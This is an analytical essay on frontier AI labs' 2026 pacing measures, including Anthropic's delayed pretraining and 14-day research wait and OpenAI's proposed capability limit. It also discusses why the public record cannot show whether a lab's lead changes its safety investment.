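The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes two further measures that Amodei announced on November 30. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the work was not good enough by January. If rivals are three months apart, six weeks is half the gap, so Anthropic lost real ground if it doesn't make up the time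 later.

The second, smaller measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If help from AI doubles the pace of research, two weeks without any AI would delay progress by a week. The actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic can keep using its older models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei recommended would total 12 to 18 months.

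Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks before, were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them. AI stocks had fallen in September after the first essay, when an industry-wide slowdown seemed possible.

OpenAI published its own essay about five hours after Amodei's. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and that the limit could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model crossed a capability threshold. 凤凰网科技 notes that the proposal was less specific than Anthropic's and gave no role to government. One suggestion was to set the thresholds using perplexity, despite the problems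 with comparing it between labs. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that it will be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

OpenAI also complained in its essay that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs held to the same standards. By its own account, it paused in September, was worse off for it, and could not tell whether anyone else was pausing too. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops before its rival notices is in the same position. Disclosing the pause two months later does little to solve the problem, because a rival can't respond to a pause it learns of only after it has ended.

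Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains differently why one company's restraint can spread. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, talented staff reward safety as customers do in the pollution model, and close competition could then increase safety. Amodei adds that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it could encourage the first from second place. He also suspects that some candidates name whatever practice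 they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

### Why the record cannot settle cause and effect

Four American companies took part in the exchange of September 12, and most of the visible restraint since then has come from two of them. With so few cases, almost any difference between the companies could explain their behaviour. Anthropic has a safety mission, recently listed on the stock market and sells mostly to businesses. Google can pay for AI from its advertising profits. If Anthropic is more careful than xAI, its position in the race is only one of several possible reasons.

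Safety investment may also help a lab take the lead. In Amodei's account, a reputation for safety attracts good researchers, who then help the company get ahead. If so, a study that found leading labs to be safer would reflect this effect as well as any effect of the lead itself. Safety work can also hide a lead, because a lab that holds back a finished model looks further behind than it is.

Following one company over time doesn't avoid the problem, because too much happened at once. In the late summer of 2026, the labs faced the Hugging Face attack, faster progress, public resignations, planned stock market listings and an election in which politicians had begun to campaign on AI. Each of these could have made a company more cautious or more eager to seem cautious, and each may have mattered more than any change in the gap between the companies.

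What outsiders know about AI labs depends on what the companies and their staff choose to reveal. Companies announce delays that reflect well on them, while the public learns about shortened testing from employees who are unhappy about it. More such employees have talked to the press at OpenAI than at most labs, so its record may look worse than that of a company that did the same things quietly.

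A sudden change in the gap between labs, unrelated to safety, would be more useful evidence of how a lead affects safety investment. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 came close to this. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's promise to bring releases forward is probably the most direct evidence of a leading lab speeding up because a rival had caught up. But it is only one executive's reaction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much testing those releases would otherwise have had. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could record such details as they happen, including when each test starts and ends, how much computing power goes to safety, and how far ahead staff believe they are.
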